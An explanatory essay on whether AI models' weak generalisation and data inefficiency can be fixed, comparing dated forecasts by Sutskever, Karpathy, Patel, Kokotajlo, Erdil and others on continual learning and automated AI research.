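Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He explained to Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*) that he thinks models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that what they learn from one task helps them much less with others.

Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first, but more extreme. Developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more, then wonder why the model lacks judgment about ordinary software. He describes a model that introduces a second bug while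 fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, and our ancestors had no use for either. He concludes that people must have a better general method of learning. That doesn't quite follow, because mathematics may reuse much older abilities, such as reasoning about space and quantity. But engineers would also need a new idea to work out which of those abilities to build in and how.

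One candidate is a better value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it ends. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and learns nothing until then. A good value function could detect after 1,000 steps that an approach was failing, so the model could learn to avoid it. Similarly, a teenager learning to drive can usually tell when a turn went badly. But Sutskever thinks a value function would only make learning faster, and that poor generalisation is the deeper problem. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them, so nobody outside SSI can judge how promising they are.

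He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Others who think the field needs new ideas give different dates:

- Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to fix the problems of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning.
- Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, said at Davos in January 2025 that the current kind of language model had perhaps three to five years left before a new approach replaced it.
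- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has a public bet that AI won't be able to do eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027.

Karpathy has also said that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from continual learning. If it needs four discoveries, one after another, and each arrives at random after an average of two and a half years, the average wait would be ten years, as in Karpathy's forecast. But there would be a one in ten chance of waiting less than about four and a half years, and a one in ten chance of waiting more than about 17. Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years is similar. If progress depends on a few discoveries, a wide range that includes some fairly early dates is reasonable.

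Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks researchers already have some of the necessary ideas. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, but calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method he helped develop. He also argues that systems have to keep learning from their own experience because the world is too complex for any simulator to prepare them for it.

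Nested learning, Google's idea of updating some parts of a network more often than others, gives some support to both optimists and sceptics. When Google published it in November 2025, Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". People still had to supply neatly packaged training data. Google's Hope model was also small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google hadn't tested whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

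In October 2026 Google described a further step, which Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains. While in use, the model holds new information in fast-changing parts. It then stops taking input for a "sleep" phase:

1. It activates unused parameters and trains them to reproduce what the fast parts have learned, so that new knowledge doesn't overwrite old knowledge.
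2. It clears the fast parts so that it can use them again.
3. It generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, keeps the most useful ones and trains on those.

The model kept almost all its ability in earlier languages as it learned to translate new ones one after another, while ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting. This result partly addresses Liu's complaint about forgetting, but it doesn't show that the model can select what to learn from months of messy work. One of the other tests also used a model with only 8 billion parameters.

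New ideas could also arrive quickly because a small team can test a promising one without the largest data centres. Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He thinks ideas have been scarce because the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing. If he is right, progress could speed up as more researchers look for new ideas, but no one can tell by how much.

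### Does the gap need to close?

In June 2026, Patel described in *The data black hole at the center of AI* how companies could succeed without making models as data-efficient as people. He imagines a person who must read every public program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to become a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who could work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can be profitable.

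Suppose it costs $50 million to collect the examples and do the computing for one skill. Training then adds five cents to the cost of each use if customers use the skill a billion times, but $50,000 if 1,000 customers use it once each. The argument therefore works best for common tasks, and Patel takes the companies' rapidly rising revenue as evidence that common tasks are worth a great deal.

Rare tasks can be hard to train for as well as expensive. In reinforcement learning, a model has to succeed occasionally before a reward can strengthen whatever it did right. In 1,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 on average will probably succeed at least once, but one that succeeds once in a million will almost certainly fail every time. In the second case, developers need experts to demonstrate the task, and there may be no expert in a task that comes up once in one company's history.

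Many jobs also include some unfamiliar work every day. Suppose an employee does 20 tasks a day, and each has a 95% chance of being covered by the model's training. On average, one task a day will be new, and only about 36% of days will have no new tasks. A company could have a person handle the exceptions, but the model would need to be able to recognise them.

Patel thinks software engineers regularly face problems very unlike anything in a model's training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes them more useful. AI developers might reply that each unfamiliar problem can become training data for the next model, so the share of such work will shrink. That seems likely in a stable job such as bookkeeping, but much less certain where people are paid to deal with whatever has just changed.

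### Leaving the research to AI

In September 2026 OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* (2026) that he now believes AI research "will be end-to-end automated". The Decoder reported that he gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

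If AI takes over AI research, a weakness that would take people decades to fix might last only months. Daniel Kokotajlo told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he expects data inefficiency and similar limitations to "melt away" soon afterward. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over the research completely in 2027.

Patel left open in June whether models that learn so inefficiently can discover how to learn efficiently. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that they can. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method. Similarly, models doing AI research entirely inside a data centre might develop a better learning method that also worked on accounts or medical records. They wouldn't need millions of examples of every job to find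 it.

Research on data efficiency seems unusually suitable for automation by AI, because a computer can score every entry in a contest such as NanoGPT Slowrun. An AI system could try thousands of changes and keep the ones that helped.

But much of AI research, including most work on explanations, has no such score. Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could delay when AI matches human researchers. Developers have plenty of code to train AI on, but few records of how good researchers choose what to work on. If training on one kind of research continues to help little with others, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training tasks for most parts of the job.

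Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". Models have learned about the Transformer from the huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs that people have written about it. Nobody will have written anything about a design that an AI system has just invented, so a model that learns poorly from a few documents may understand the new design less well than the old one. The system could write its own tutorials, but this would take time and computing power, and models often learn less from such text than from human-written text.

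Forethought replies that these problems would slow each step without stopping progress from accelerating. Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI software doubles the amount of research AI can do, and each doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third less than seven. If a lack of data makes every doubling take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. But if each doubling requires three times as much research as the last, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even without a shortage of data.

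Nobody knows which case is realistic. Forethought itself says that a shortage of computing power could "very plausibly" prevent an explosion, because some improvements only work well in larger training runs. Sutskever doubts that many copies of the same researcher would be worth much, since research benefits from people who think differently, and models trained on the same data tend to think alike.

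Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped correct the Chinchilla formula, puts the chance of a runaway feedback loop within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that better AI could make so much more progress with a fixed supply of computers and data.

The measurements so far are mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of development. The same month, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR published an independent assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic on 5 November (cited in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the interview covered why revenue growth was slowing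 if METR said that AI progress had doubled. If METR was measuring the same thing as Anthropic, the September finding was soon out of date. But one doubling doesn't show that the loop will sustain itself, because the next improvement may be much harder to find.

Companies can probably largely automate AI research without human-level data efficiency, because they can collect a lot of data about their own work and check many of the results. It is much less clear that this automation would be enough to produce human-level data efficiency within a few years.

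### Predictions with dates

*Perspectives on continual learning* collects many of the predictions about this ability, and the table adds some about general AI and automated research. The last column gives each speaker's main interest in the subject.

| Speaker | Made in | Prediction | Due | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Sells AI models |
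| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | 50% chance that AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | 2032 | Podcast carries advertising from AI companies |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | 50% chance of the same | End of 2028 | Runs a forecasting nonprofit |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents' main problems solved in about a decade | About 2035 | Ran an AI education company |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | AI learns as well as a person in 5–20 years | 2030–2045 | Runs SSI |
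| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning probably solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Works at Anthropic |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Clear "within the year" that notes and context are enough | Early 2027 at the latest | Writes a newsletter on AI |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 | Sells AI models |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | One in three chance of superintelligence within a year | November 2027 | On the OpenAI Foundation's board |
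| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | 50% chance of full automation | 2040 | Works at Google DeepMind |

Douglas's prediction is almost due. His boss, Dario Amodei, said in mid-2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and some people wondered whether Anthropic had made a private breakthrough. By late November 2026 no breakthrough was public, and Google's sleep method was still at the research stage. Unless notes count as "satisfying", Douglas was probably too optimistic.

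Mowshowitz predicted only that notes and context would be enough, and his forecast has held up better. But systems that keep notes have had mixed results, so it isn't yet clear that he was right to expect notes to be "plenty good enough".

Anthropic forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by early 2027, which is a few months away. Redwood Research was sceptical of this in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* A model that matched them only in mathematics would fall well short of the forecast.

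Most of these predictions suit the speaker's business. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit if investors believe progress will continue. Sutskever's company, SSI, benefits if investors believe its competitors' methods will stop producing progress. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI had raised $7 billion. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build systems that learn continually, and LeCun has a company developing an alternative to language models.

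Other experts' views are harder to explain this way. Erdil works for a leading laboratory but gives a later date than most of its competitors do. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that laboratories should pause improvements to their algorithms until they have better security, which would not serve OpenAI's commercial interest.

People without an obvious stake disagree too. In the *Perspectives on continual learning* survey, five of the seven researchers who answered gave less than a 50% chance that agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years. The highest and lowest answers to each forecasting question were 70 percentage points apart. The sample is too small to show what most researchers think.

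Patel's change of mind is informative because he has argued for both longer and shorter timelines. By November 2026 he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. But he still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He can hold both views because he now expects AI to speed up its own development. A person can agree with Sutskever that the field needs new ideas and still expect them soon.

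### Different meanings of "overcome"

Some of the disagreement is about definitions, so Mowshowitz and Liu could both be right about the same model. Mowshowitz accepts notes as a solution to continual learning. Liu thinks a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing and absorb the new knowledge without losing the old.

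Patel's argument about shared costs also uses an easier standard. If a model processes invoices as well as an accountant, the company using it doesn't need to care how many examples the model's training took.

People also disagree about what counts as a new idea. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an October 2025 article quoted in the same collection, said that long-term memory needed a breakthrough but probably not a completely new approach. It suggested something on the scale of o1-preview, the model in which OpenAI introduced long chains of thought. Lambert might call such an advance better training and Sutskever might call it a discovery, but both could still expect it in the same year.

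The factual disagreements are about how well training on some tasks prepares a model for others, how much work is truly unfamiliar, and how much faster research goes when AI does it.

### What would change their minds?

Researchers could test generalisation by choosing a trade for which developers have bought no expert examples, giving a model the same manual and the same few weeks of practice as a human trainee, and repeating the test with each new model. Sutskever would have good reason to reconsider his view if ordinary improvements in training brought models level with the trainees, and Lambert would have good reason to reconsider his if models stopped improving on this test while their scores on public benchmarks kept rising.

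Companies could test whether broad training is enough by recording the share of tasks a model has to pass to a person because they are unfamiliar. A steady fall in that share, without a matching rise in spending on expert data, would count against Patel's doubts. His bet on software engineers is a weaker test because cheaper software might increase demand for engineers even if models could do most of their present work.

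OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Meeting that target would test whether automated research can speed up gains in data efficiency. If data efficiency is improving no faster a year later, it would be hard to believe that the weakness will disappear. If AI systems instead design methods that cut the data leading models need tenfold in a year, Erdil's 10–20% would look much too low.

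Some evidence should come sooner. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence the same year. If AI can do what Erdil expects by the end of 2027 but nothing much beyond that, his view of the pace will look better than Kokotajlo's.
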